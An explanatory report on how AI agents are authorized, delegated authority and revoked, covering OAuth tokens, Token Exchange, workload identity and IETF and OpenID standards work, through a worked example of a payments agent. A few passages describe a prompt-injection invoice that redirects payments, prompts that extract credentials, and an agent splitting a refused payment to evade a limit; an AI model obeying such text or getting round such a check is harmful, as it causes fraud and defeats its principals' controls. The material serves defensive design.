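# Authorization, delegation and revocation for AI agents: the standards being written and the controls enterprises use

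## How an AI agent gets permission to act

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions in other systems with limited human supervision, such as reading a mailbox, updating a customer record or moving money. The model only produces output such as text. A surrounding program gives the model a task and context, works out from the output which tool to call, calls it, returns the result to the model and repeats until the task ends. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop and concludes that an agent is, to the systems it calls, another program making requests, and that it needs an identifier and credentials as other programs do.

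A system that receives an agent's request must establish who is making it (authentication) and whether that party may do what it is asking to do (authorization). An agent's authorization usually depends on its principal, the person or organization on whose authority it acts. Delegation means that the principal passes authority to the agent while the agent remains identifiable as a separate actor. Revocation means withdrawing that authority before it would have expired.

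Suppose Alice, who works in a company's finance department, has 200 supplier invoices to pay. She has an agent pay them through the bank's payment service, one every 20 seconds, with a limit of $10,000 per payment. Before each payment, the agent sends the invoice to a second agent, which compares it with the purchase order and reports whether they match. The run takes about 67 minutes, and Alice does not plan to watch it.

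### From consent to payment

The crudest method is for Alice to give the agent her bank password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with giving a password to any third-party application. The application has to store the password. It gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The user cannot cut off one application without changing the password, which cuts off all the others too.

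OAuth, the protocol Hardt's document defines, replaces the password with an access token, a credential that a client presents to a service to show what it may do. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols, published version 2.0 in 2012. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), still a draft, consolidates that version with later security advice. OAuth is now used for agents too. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), the developers around the Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted way of connecting AI models to outside tools, have converged on OAuth 2.1.

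OAuth has four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, here Alice. The client is the application that wants access, here the payments agent. The authorization server issues tokens after checking consent and policy, and the resource server holds the data or performs the action and checks the token. The bank runs both servers. One payment then goes like this:

1. The agent sends Alice's browser to the bank's authorization server, with a request that identifies the agent and lists the access it wants.
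2. Alice logs in there and approves the request. The server sends a temporary code back to the agent through her browser. Her password never reaches the agent.
3. The agent contacts the authorization server directly, hands over the code and authenticates itself with its own credential.
4. The server checks the code and the credential and issues an access token.
5. The agent presents the token to the payment service, along with the request: pay $4,200 to this supplier for this invoice.
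6. The payment service validates the token, checks that the request is permitted and makes the payment.

Alice takes part in the first two steps only. The last two repeat 200 times without her.

OAuth by itself covers authorization but not user authentication. OpenID Connect, a separate protocol built on top of it, verifies that the person at the login screen is Alice.

In step 1, the agent requests access using scopes, which are short strings such as `payments:create`. OAuth provides a parameter for scopes but leaves their values and meanings almost entirely to each authorization server. The server may grant less than the client requested, but it must then tell the client what it granted. Scopes work well for separating kinds of access. For example, a client with only a read-only scope cannot change anything. They are poorly suited to expressing Alice's instructions, because `payments:create`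 alone doesn't include the $10,000 limit, the list of 200 invoices or the lunchtime deadline.

Access tokens are usually short-lived, to limit the damage if one leaks. Suppose the bank's tokens last an hour. At three payments a minute, the agent pays 180 invoices before its token expires and the payment service rejects it, with 20 invoices still unpaid. To continue without asking Alice again, the agent can use a refresh token, a second and typically longer-lived credential. It sends this only to the authorization server, which returns a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. If the bank has revoked the refresh token, the exchange fails and the agent has to restart the consent process.

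### How the bank checks a token

The payment service can check a token in two ways, and how hard it is to stop an agent depends largely on which one the service uses.

A self-contained token carries the authorization inside it, with a digital signature from the authorization server. The common format is the JSON Web Token, or JWT. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, specifies the fields ("claims") that such a token contains. For Alice's agent they would look like this:

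| Claim | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | who issued the token | the bank's authorization server |
| `aud` | which service should accept it | the bank's payment service |
| `sub` | on whose behalf | Alice |
| `client_id` | which client obtained it | the payments agent |
| `scope` | what access it gives | `payments:create` |
| `iat`, `exp` | when it was issued, when it expires | 09:00, 10:00 |
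| `jti` | a unique identifier for this token | a random string |

The payment service checks that the token is the right type, comes from the expected issuer, names the service as its audience, has a valid signature under the issuer's published keys and has not expired. It does this locally, so the checks are fast and work even if the authorization server is down. But the service also doesn't learn of changes made after the token was issued. If Alice withdraws her consent at 09:15, the agent's token still passes every check until it expires at 10:00.

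An opaque token is a reference, a random string with no readable content, so the payment service has to query the issuer about it. This procedure is called introspection. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), the service sends the token to the authorization server and gets back a short record. If the token is valid, the record has `active` set to true and can include the scope, client, user and expiry time. Otherwise, `active` is set to false and the record should not explain why. A service that checks before each payment detects a withdrawn permission within 20 seconds but makes 200 extra calls. The specification lets services cache the answers to save some of those calls, but cached answers can be out of date, and a five-minute cache could let through 15 more payments.

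The authorization server decides how long a "short-lived" token lasts. In the specifications' sample data, the timestamps in Richer's example are 100 minutes apart, longer than Alice's entire run, and those in Bertocci's example token are 245 days apart. These values weren't intended as recommendations, but they show that a token can follow the format exactly and still remain valid for months after the job ends.

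An ordinary token is a bearer token, so anyone who holds a copy can use it as the rightful client would. Binding the token to a cryptographic key makes a copy unusable without that key. Under the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, the client has a key pair, the authorization server ties the token to the public key, and the client attaches proof to its requests that it holds the private key. Hardt and colleagues recommend binding tokens this way but do not require it. Zagidulin and Caballero (2026), in *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, call bearer tokens dangerous at any layer of an agent system, because tokens tend to turn up in logs and in the text that agents feed to their models. Binding only helps if the model cannot reach the private key, so they would keep the key outside the agent, in a more predictable component that uses it on the agent's behalf.

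### Where the decision is made

A valid token doesn't prove that a payment is within Alice's limit. The same token would accompany the $4,200 payment and a $12,500 payment that exceeds her limit.

Security architects divide this last check between two components. A policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point intercepts the request and applies that decision. In the example, the enforcement point is a gateway in front of the payment service. It sends the facts (Alice, the payments agent, create payment, $12,500) to a decision service, which compares them with the company's rule and returns "deny". South recommends the separation because it lets a security team manage policy in one place while developers work on the application, and because the gateway is a natural place to read the user and the agent from the token as separate parties.

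This is somewhat at odds with one of OAuth's original attractions. Hardt and colleagues say OAuth simplifies matters by having the authorization server evaluate policy once, when it creates the token, so that the resource server only has to validate the token afterwards. That works for a question like "may this client read Alice's transactions?", whose answer stays the same between requests, but not for an amount that first appears in the request. The bank could write the limit into the token, but something would still have to compare a payment of 12,500 with the limit of 10,000 when the payment is made. Agents make many requests of this kind, so more decisions move to the time of the action, which adds a policy check to each payment.

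### Three ways to equip an agent

So far, Alice's agent has had its own identity. Many agents don't, and the shortcuts they use instead differ mainly in what the audit log records and what else breaks when someone has to stop the agent quickly.

**The user's own login.** Alice gives the agent her password, or copies a token from her session into its prompt, which Zagidulin and Caballero describe as increasingly common. This is impersonation, because the agent acts with Alice's credentials and the bank cannot tell the two apart. If the log shows Alice making 200 payments and one went to the wrong account, the log doesn't show whether she or the agent sent it. South calls this situation "a black hole for accountability and forensics". Revoking the agent's access also means revoking Alice's.

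**A shared service account or API key.** A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, and an API key is a fixed secret string that a program sends with its requests. Suppose the finance department's payments agent, nightly reporting job and old reconciliation script all use the same key. The log records only the account name, so it shows neither Alice nor which of the three programs acted. Disabling the key to stop the agent also stops the other two programs. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity because they are bearer secrets that convey no identity, tend to be long-lived, and are tedious to replace.

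**The agent has its own identity.** It registers as a client, authenticates with its own short-lived credential and gets a token that identifies Alice in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`, so the log can record both. The bank can cancel the agent's access without logging Alice out or interrupting the reporting job.

The minimum audit record that Kasselman and colleagues propose includes the authenticated agent, the user or system that delegated to it, the resource, the action and the decision. The record can't identify the agent if it borrows Alice's login, or Alice if the agent uses a shared key. Only a separate identity for the agent lets the record include both, and even then it depends on how the agent got its token. In OAuth's client credentials flow, a program obtains a token on its own account with no user involved. Bertocci has the `sub` claim identify the client in that case, so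 the token doesn't identify Alice. That suits an agent with standing authority of its own but is wrong for one acting for Alice. The client identifier may also fail to distinguish between copies of an agent. If the company runs five copies of the payments agent under one `client_id`, the log does not show which of them sent payment 137.

### Why agents strain these arrangements

None of the mechanisms above are new, and Kasselman and colleagues argue that most of them should stay as they are. They see developers reinventing existing mechanisms, and their draft defines no new protocol. Zagidulin and Caballero take nearly the opposite view, that agents based on language models "completely break" the assumptions of conventional access control. South takes a middle position, that OAuth handles agents well when they work inside one organization's systems with the user present, but may fall short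 when they cross organizational boundaries or work for hours unattended. South's view fits Alice's case best, because the six steps worked and the trouble comes from how the agent behaves once it has the token.

An administrator can read a conventional payment script and grant exactly the access it uses, but an agent chooses its actions at run time, so nobody can list in advance exactly what access it will use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats this problem as unsolved. Its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks the public how to give an agent no more access than it needs, a principle called least privilege, when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. Instructions to agents are also less precise. South points out that a click on a "Pay" button is a clear record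 of intent. An instruction to "pay this month's suppliers" leaves the agent to work out whether that includes a disputed invoice. Kasselman and colleagues assume that some planning step turns the task into a list of access requests, but leave that step out of scope.

Agents can also be short-lived. The payments agent might start a new checking agent for each invoice and discard it seconds later. Setting up 200 accounts by hand for these agents would be impractical. An identifier that existed for eight seconds also wouldn't help anyone find the responsible party a month later, so responsibility has to be traceable to whoever assigned the task.

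In a prompt injection attack, the agent treats text it reads as an instruction. For example, an invoice could say that the supplier has changed banks and give a new account number. If the agent pays that account, the token is genuine, the scope is right and the amount is under $10,000, so the payment passes every check described above. Authorization can limit the loss without detecting the fraud, but a per-payment cap doesn't limit the total. A hijacked agent could send $10,000 every 20 seconds, or $1.8 million in an hour, without exceeding the cap.

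Because of the same weakness, a well-crafted prompt may extract any credential the model can access. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require that the language model have no access to credentials. An employee may avoid misusing a company account for fear of losing her job, but Zagidulin and Caballero note that no such deterrent works on an agent.

Asking Alice to approve every payment would close some of these gaps, but she would get a prompt every 20 seconds for over an hour and lose most of the benefit of using an agent. South expects people who get that many prompts to approve them by reflex. According to Kasselman and colleagues, if she confirmed a payment in the agent's own window, her click would not be authorization until the authorization server had turned it into a grant.

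Three questions about Alice's morning remain open. If the checking agent approves a forged invoice and the payments agent pays it, can anyone reconstruct who passed authority to whom? If Alice changes her mind at invoice 90, how does the authority end when a valid token is still in use and a second agent may be halfway through its work? And what does the agent do when the bank refuses to pay the $12,500 invoice? It could stop, ask for Alice's manager to approve the payment, or split the invoice into two payments of $6,250, each of which the bank would accept.

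## Who is writing the standards, and how far each has got

No finished standard fully answers any of these three questions. The main bodies working on them are the IETF and the OpenID Foundation, the organization behind OpenID Connect. Their documents range from one person's proposal to specifications that vendors can safely build on, and a proposal can look almost the same as a specification that is ready to use.

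### What each kind of document is worth

Every IETF specification starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit. A draft lapses after six months unless its authors post a new version, and each one carries a standard notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. An individual draft represents only its authors. If an IETF working group adopts it, the group decides what goes into it. The draft then goes through a last call for comments and a review by the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the IETF's area directors, before publication as an RFC. An RFC doesn't expire, and its text never changes. Some RFCs are purely informational, while those meant as standards start at a level called Proposed Standard.

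The file name is the quickest way to tell an individual draft from an adopted one. The names of adopted OAuth drafts begin with `draft-ietf-oauth`. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists what OAuth lacks for agents. It is an individual draft because its file name begins with `draft-chen-oauth`, even though "OAuth Working Group" appears at the top of its first page.

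The OpenID Foundation issues a Final Specification after a working group recommends a text, the public has 60 days to review it, and the members vote. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026), a summary by an engineer at an identity software vendor, gives the timetable for one such text, a profile of the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which lets systems warn each other about revoked sessions. Its review was to end on 25 September 2026 and the vote on 10 October. The Foundation's community groups instead publish discussion papers, which offer expert advice but are not specifications that anyone can conform to.

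The difference matters to a buyer. Alice's company could require its bank to support a particular RFC, but if it required an individual draft, the authors might have renamed, rewritten or dropped it by the time the bank delivered.

### OAuth's new charter

The OAuth working group's charter, which defines what the group may work on, had been the same since January 2016. Deb Cooley, the area director responsible for the group, started a revision in May 2026. The IESG put the draft charter out for public comment on 21 May in *WG Review* (2026). According to the history in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the IESG approved it on 4 June with no objections.

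One of the five work items in the IETF's approved text is "Complex Delegation". It covers new mechanisms or extensions for authorizing automated agents that work on behalf of users, including agents that act across several organizations' systems. The IETF's wording of 7 May covered only the cross-organization case, so work on an agent that stayed within its own company's systems would arguably have been out of scope.

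The approval commits the group to a subject but not to a design or a date. The draft charter had three milestones, one for a digital credential format, due in July 2026, and two due in December, for OAuth 2.1 and for Transaction Tokens, which carry the user's identity and the context of a request between services inside one organization. No milestone covers a new delegation mechanism for agents. Mohamed Boucadair, a member of the IESG, had suggested an item on troubleshooting because complicated delegation makes good error reporting more necessary, but the approved charter doesn't include one.

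Three days before the approval, the group held an interim meeting on agents. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher, a co-author of Transaction Tokens, had asked the AI model Claude to find and sort the Internet-Drafts on agents and delegation. It found 32 from the previous six months. Seven dealt with delegation mechanics, and the rest with agent identity, discovery, audit and related topics. The figures are approximate because a model did the sorting. They are also out of date, because in August DeCock cited a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed for the OAuth group.

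Fletcher told the meeting that even the 32 were more than he could process. He had agreed to review one and found nothing of substance in it. He wondered how many of the drafts had been deployed and how many were written by AI. Several unrelated authors had each named their protocol AIP.

Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, one of the group's two chairs, answered that documents the group has already adopted come first. Anyone proposing a new one needs to show that it has been discussed on the mailing list and that people intend to implement and deploy it. Fletcher doubted that a wider charter would help "if it's the same three people doing all the work". The group is short of reviewers, and new drafts keep arriving. The IETF's index of the OAuth mailing list shows two new drafts announced on 6 November alone, one on "agent passports" and one on "proof of intent".

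### Workload identity, agent sessions and audit

The IETF's group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) specifies how one workload, meaning a running piece of software, proves its identity to another. The group's work didn't begin with AI agents, but Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload and reuse the group's identifiers and credentials. Those foundations are nearly complete. According to the IETF's notes of the WIMSE meeting in Vienna on 20 July 2026, the draft on credentials was in last call within the group, and last call had been requested for several companion drafts.

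The agent draft by Kasselman and colleagues was still an individual submission at that point. They asked WIMSE to adopt it. Most speakers were in favor, and co-chair Justin Richer promised a formal call for adoption soon. One speaker objected that the draft conflates definitions. Pam Dingle of Microsoft doubted that every agent is a workload, citing one that has only a client ID and a secret. At the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) in June, area director Charles Eckel had supported the work but wanted the group to finish its existing documents first.

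Two further efforts were still trying to become working groups. The IETF tests such proposals in a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF, and it held one on Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) in Vienna on 23 July. The proponents, from companies including Nokia, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba, want a common layer to hold together a long interaction among several agents, so that an instruction like "cancel the hotel, keep the flight" reaches every party it affects. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give these results from the shows of hands:

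| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Attendees endorsed the charter just after rejecting its scope, so the vote is better read as support for having a group than for this plan. Three times as many people were willing to write or review as to implement, an imbalance Shekh-Yusef's filter is meant to correct. The results weren't binding, and the chairs took the charter back to a mailing list for revision.

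Even if agentproto becomes a group, it won't settle Alice's questions. Suresh Krishnan, one of the proponents, expected the OAuth group to handle authorization. Stephen Farrell objected that the authorization information passed among agents would be very complicated and that nobody had shown it could be handled safely. Dingle suggested adding revocation to the charter because revoking a session is harder than starting one, especially if the agent is no longer available. DAWN, a parallel proposal on how agents discover one another, was moving faster. According to the IETF's notes of its Vienna session, area director Éric Vyncke thought DAWN could be ready for chartering by November if discussion progressed in September.

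The other proposed group is AUDIT, for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, and it bears directly on Alice's question about the forged invoice. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, have each participant record its own part. In Alice's case:

1. The system where Alice gives her instruction records her approval.
2. The payments agent records that it passed an invoice to the checking agent, and the checking agent records its result.
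3. The bank records the payment as it received it, rather than as the agent described it.
4. A shared identifier travels with every request, so an auditor can join the records afterwards.

An agent's log of its own actions proves little to an outsider, so the design has a separate audit service sign the records. The service can also register them in an append-only log so that nobody can later deny or alter them. An auditor could use these records to establish that the checking agent wrongly reported a match and that the payments agent relied on that report. The trail breaks if any participant fails to pass the identifier along.

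*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, an IETF session request, calls for a new working group and already names a proposed chair. AUDIT would record a delegation chain without specifying how to build one. When a developer asked for guidance on chains that include steps outside OAuth, Kuehlewind (2026) replied on the mailing list that composing such chains was out of scope. In September, Kuehlewind and Birkholz posted a second version of the architecture, which is still an individual draft, and removed "AI" from its title. Participants on the OAuth list were discussing the AUDIT session in the days before IETF 127, the November meeting in San Francisco, so the group was still a proposal as of 12 November.

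### The OpenID Foundation and the Decentralized Identity Foundation

A community group at the OpenID Foundation produced the whitepaper that South edited. The foundation's announcement, *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025), repeats South's point that existing standards work better for supervised agents inside one organization than for agents that cross organizational boundaries. It adds two harder cases, agents that create other agents and agents that make thousands of decisions a day.

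A year later, the standards bodies have made very uneven progress on these problems. They have made the most progress on authorization across organizations. DeCock reports that the IESG has approved *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, which is now on its way to becoming a Proposed Standard. It lets a client get a short-lived grant from its own organization's authorization server and exchange it for an access token at another organization's authorization server, to which the grant is addressed.

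Delegation from one agent to another has received much less standards work. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new token field that lists each delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li and colleagues, 2026) would let a client issue a subordinate token with part of its own authority. Both appeared in March as individual drafts.

The OpenID Foundation also has a working group, AuthZEN, which specifies how policy enforcement points query policy decision points and is working on a profile for requests that need someone's approval. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that promotes identity systems without a central provider, has produced reports on delegated authority, one of which reached working-group consensus on 17 November 2026.

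### What OAuth still lacks

Chen and colleagues have compiled the fullest list of unmet requirements. They work through 11 use cases, from a picnic planner to an automated response to a hacked laptop, and identify six major gaps, most of which would affect Alice's run.

1. OAuth collects permissions at the start, but an agent discovers what it needs as it works. If invoice 60 is in euros, the agent may need a currency-exchange permission that nobody thought to request at 09:00.
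2. There is no standard way for an agent to pause and put a question to the user. A consent screen offers "grant" or "deny", so Alice can't ask which invoice the request is for.
3. A token doesn't give the bank a verifiable chain of delegation. The bank can validate the last agent's token without being able to check how authority reached that agent.
4. The standard revocation request cancels one token at a time. No standard command cancels everything that belongs to one task, user or client, and the remaining tokens keep working while an administrator goes through them.
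5. OAuth authorizes clients one by one, not as a group. In Chen and colleagues' example, a user allows 100 units for a business trip, and a flight agent and a hotel agent each stay within their own permission but overspend together.
6. A token shows what the agent may do, not that a person approved a particular action. Chen and colleagues want signed evidence that ties the approval to the amount and the recipient, and a check of that evidence before anything irreversible happens. They add that an agent can click "Approve" itself, so a click no longer proves that a human consented.

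Some of the hardest requirements appear only in the use cases. In one, a manufacturer's purchasing agent contacts a supplier that has never dealt with the manufacturer. The supplier has to establish who operates the agent, whether it has authority for this order, which employee it acts for, and whether anyone has revoked that authority. It has to do this within its normal response time and without calling the manufacturer's servers. Identity chaining doesn't help because it requires the two authorization servers to have exchanged keys beforehand. The supplier would also be relying on revocation data that may be out of date, so Chen and colleagues ask for a known limit on the age of that data.

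In another case, a note-taking service has no authorization server and no login page to send the user to. The only practical option is to copy a long-lived API key into the agent's settings, which brings back the problems of shared keys.

The list is useful but has no formal standing. Chen and colleagues, who come mainly from Chinese telecoms and internet organizations, thank Hardt and others for feedback, and the IETF's material for the July OAuth session includes slides on the draft. The third gap is somewhat overstated. Elsewhere in the draft, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that OAuth's existing Token Exchange specification can represent the current and earlier actors in a chain. The bank lacks a way to verify that each step was legitimate and passed on no more authority than the one before. They also think that the agent, not OAuth, should interpret what the user meant, and that OAuth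 isn't suited to managing permissions on a user's own computer.

### Extend OAuth, replace it, or define the problem first

The main dispute over strategy is whether extensions can close these gaps. Kasselman wants to keep OAuth and add only the missing pieces. Aaron Parecki of the identity company Okta, an editor of OAuth 2.1, is taking the same approach. He co-wrote *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which combines OAuth extensions for cross-domain identity, policy, evidence of consent and delegation over several steps. Companies already run OAuth servers, and Kasselman told the June interim meeting that replacing infrastructure could take nearly a decade.

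The drawback of this approach is complexity. Yaron Sheffer wanted WIMSE to take on Kasselman's draft, but complained that it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and left unclear where WIMSE ends and OAuth begins. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's audit architecture builds on ten specifications for authority and delegation alone, and six of those were still drafts in May. Each specification may be sound by itself, but every company that uses them together has to combine them correctly.

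Dick Hardt, who edited OAuth 2.0, now believes OAuth doesn't have the right foundation for what agents need, and is developing a new protocol called AAuth. In June he counted three deployments and four more on the way, and said he wasn't sure it had traction yet. He also advised people to keep using OAuth if it meets their needs. Shekh-Yusef was willing to discuss AAuth inside the OAuth group and decide later whether it needed its own group. On 5 November, Hardt posted to the IETF's OAuth list under the subject "AAuth working group at OpenID foundation", which suggests he sees the protocol's future at that foundation instead.

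Fletcher and Bjorn Hjelm want to agree on the problem before choosing a solution. Hjelm told the June interim meeting that he saw a bunch of solutions but no agreement on what they were meant to solve, and that people used different names for the same thing. Fletcher thinks delegation needs more than the existing token fields for the user and the acting party, and wants a layered design that keeps simple cases simple. Kasselman was skeptical about a shared terminology because people start such projects and never finish them. Hardt proposed testing new drafts on whether they define the problem and explain why it can't be solved another way.

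These positions are largely compatible. Kasselman allows that the infrastructure may eventually need an overhaul, and the charter permits both extensions and new mechanisms. For now, the two approaches compete for the time of a small group of reviewers. For a company like Alice's, which pays through a bank it already deals with, extending OAuth is probably the better choice, because the two organizations can exchange keys in advance and most of the necessary components exist. The case for a new protocol is stronger when agents deal with strangers, because existing cross-domain methods depend on prior trust. However, three deployments aren't enough to show that AAuth would do better.

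The table gives the latest status of the main documents, with the date of that status.

| Document | Body | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth charter with "Complex Delegation" | IETF | Approved | 4 June 2026 |
| *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* | IETF, OAuth group | IESG approval; on track for Proposed Standard | August 2026 |
| *Transaction Tokens* | IETF, OAuth group | Working-group draft, version 11; due at the IESG in December 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
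| *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* | IETF, OAuth group | Working-group draft; due at the IESG in December 2026 | May 2026 |
| Workload identity credentials | IETF, WIMSE group | Working-group last call | 20 July 2026 |
| *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* | IETF | Individual draft; WIMSE call for adoption promised | 20 July 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues, *Chain Delegation* | IETF | Individual draft; expiry date 18 September 2026 | March 2026 |
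| Li and colleagues, *Delegated Authorization* | IETF | Individual draft | March 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues, *Integration Framework* | IETF | Individual draft | 6 July 2026 |
| Chen and colleagues, gap analysis | IETF | Individual draft, version 03 | 25 August 2026 |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz, audit architecture | IETF | Individual draft, version 01 | 7 September 2026 |
| Agentproto charter | IETF | Proposed; scope under revision | 23 July 2026 |
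| CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0 | OpenID Foundation | In public review; vote due 26 September to 10 October | August 2026 |
| *Identity Management for Agentic AI* | OpenID Foundation | Community-group whitepaper | 7 October 2025 |
| Delegated-authority report | Decentralized Identity Foundation | Working-group consensus | 17 November 2026 |

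## Telling the agent apart from the person behind it

The bank must be able to tell the payments agent from Alice before anyone can reconstruct how the agent got its authority. One finished OAuth specification, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes delegation, where the service can see that the agent is representing Alice, from impersonation, where it sees only Alice.

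An agent impersonates a user when the service receiving its request can't distinguish the two, however narrow the agent's access. For example, an authorization server could issue a token that identifies only Alice, permits only payments and works only once. An agent using that token would still be impersonating Alice, even if the authorization server had a record that the token was for an agent, because the payment service would receive only Alice's identity.

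### Where the line is hard to draw

If Alice copies a token from her browser session into the agent's prompt, she has delegated the job in the everyday sense, but the agent is still impersonating her. The `client_id` in the token identifies the web application she signed in to, so the bank's log also records the wrong software.

An agent can also act under its own identity with no user behind it, such as one that pays a company's rent each month on standing authority. Jones and colleagues count a party that acts on its own behalf as neither delegating nor impersonating. But if employees can send the agent messages, an employee with no right to make payments could get one made by asking. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority because someone with less authority tricked it or told it to. One remedy is for the agent to use a delegated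 token whenever a person gives the instruction, and its own token only for scheduled work.

Alice and her colleague Bob might share one running agent. Even with a correct delegated token for each of them, the agent can use Bob's token for Alice's invoice. It can also read a document with Bob's access and rely on it in a payment for Alice, and no token format prevents this. The surrounding program, rather than the model, should therefore select the token and keep the two users' data apart. A payment can also have two principals, as when company policy requires Alice to submit it and Bob to approve it, but a token's `sub` claim holds only one.

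### Exchanging Alice's token for the agent's

When the payments agent is itself a registered client, `client_id` identifies it. Suppose instead that the company runs all its finance agents inside one application, which the bank knows as a single client. Alice signs in, and the application gets an access token for her from the bank. It then uses Token Exchange to get a separate token for the payments agent:

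1. The application authenticates to the bank's authorization server and requests an exchange. If the server skipped this authentication, anyone who stole a token could trade it for others.
2. The application sends two tokens. The subject token represents Alice, and the actor token represents the payments agent.
3. It specifies the service where the agent will use the new token and the scopes it needs. A request that lists several services and several scopes asks for every scope at every service, so a short list is safer.
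4. The server validates both tokens and applies its policy. Alice's token may contain a `may_act` claim, which identifies a party that is allowed to act for her. If the claim identifies the payments agent, the server can refuse the same exchange for the reporting agent.
5. The server returns the new token and normally its lifetime. It must also state the scope if it granted something different from the request.

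The actor token is what makes delegation possible. In Jones and colleagues' impersonation example, the client sends only a subject token and gets back a token with the same `sub` and no actor. Sending both tokens still doesn't guarantee delegation, because the authorization server decides whether the new token will identify both parties. If the bank's server does include both, the decoded token could look like this:

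```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "client_id": "company-finance-app",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "iat": 1793610000,
  "exp": 1793613600,
  "jti": "8f2c6e17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent"
  }
}
```

The two long numbers are times in seconds, one hour apart. The `act` claim, short for "actor", identifies the party now using Alice's authority. Each party can draw different conclusions from the exchange and the token:

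| Party | What it can conclude | What it can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | Alice's token and the agent's credential were both valid at the time of the exchange | That Alice knew about the exchange |
| Payment service | The authorization server has permitted the payments agent to create payments for Alice during this hour | That Alice approved this invoice, or that the sender is really the agent, if the token is a bearer token |
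| Auditor | The payment came in on the agent's token and not on Alice's own | Which running copy of the agent sent it, or why |
| Finance application | The lifetime and scope that came back with the token | Anything inside an access token, which clients should treat as unreadable |

The exchange also leaves no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the bank cancels the token that Alice's session used, the agent's token keeps working unless the bank has built its own way to pass the cancellation on.

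### Why two claims may be too few

Like George Fletcher, McGuinness (2026) thinks delegation needs more than `sub` and `act`. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* points out that `sub` may identify a person, a service account, an AI agent or some other workload, with no standard way to tell which. A bank that wanted to stop AI agents from paying new suppliers would have to work out which of its customers' identifiers belonged to agents. McGuinness adds a label, `sub_profile`, for the type of party. A service whose rules depend on the type must treat an actor without the label as unclassified, and should apply its stricter policy.

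The name in `act` can also be ambiguous, because two of the bank's customers may both have an agent called `payments-agent`. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that identifying an actor may require an issuer as well as a name, but they leave the issuer optional. McGuinness requires it.

Many deployments omit `act` and infer the actor from `client_id`. In the token above, that would identify the actor as `company-finance-app`, which is the same for every finance agent the company runs. The inference also fails when a request passes through an intermediary or into another organization. Each kind of token has its own conventions, so the actor's identity can be lost when a server converts one kind into another. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) describes a similar problem with longer delegation chains.

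Most of these are consistency problems. Jones and colleagues allow extra identity claims inside `act`, so one bank and one customer can already agree on an issuer and a type label. A common profile matters more when a service receives agents from organizations it has no such agreement with. McGuinness's profile is an individual draft from April 2026 that expires on 1 November.

### Giving the agent its own identity

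The `act` claim is only as reliable as the credential behind it, and a shared key can't show which program used it.

Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, a web-style address that is unique within a trust domain, such as one company's systems. They describe SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, as a widely deployed and mature version of the same model, though they recommend no particular product. The payments agent's SPIFFE identifier might be `spiffe://company.example/finance/payments-agent`.

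Anyone can copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The agent gets one without anybody typing a secret into a settings file:

1. The company's platform starts the agent.
2. A provisioning component gathers evidence about what is running and where, such as the platform's own records, a measurement of the software or a statement from the hardware.
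3. It checks this evidence against the company's policy.
4. If the evidence passes, the component issues a short-lived credential, and it repeats the process before the credential expires.

An agent that fails a later check gets no replacement credential. Kasselman and colleagues regard short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. How well this works for the payments agent depends on the credential's lifetime. With a ten-minute credential, the agent could send up to 30 more payments after failing a check.

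The agent can present its credential in two main ways. With mutual TLS, the agent and the service show each other a certificate as they open an encrypted connection. This works well unless a proxy or gateway sits between them, because the proxy ends the agent's connection and opens a new one. The agent can instead sign each request with its private key, so that proof of its identity passes through the proxy. Because someone could replay a signed request elsewhere, the proofs expire quickly and specify the service they are for.

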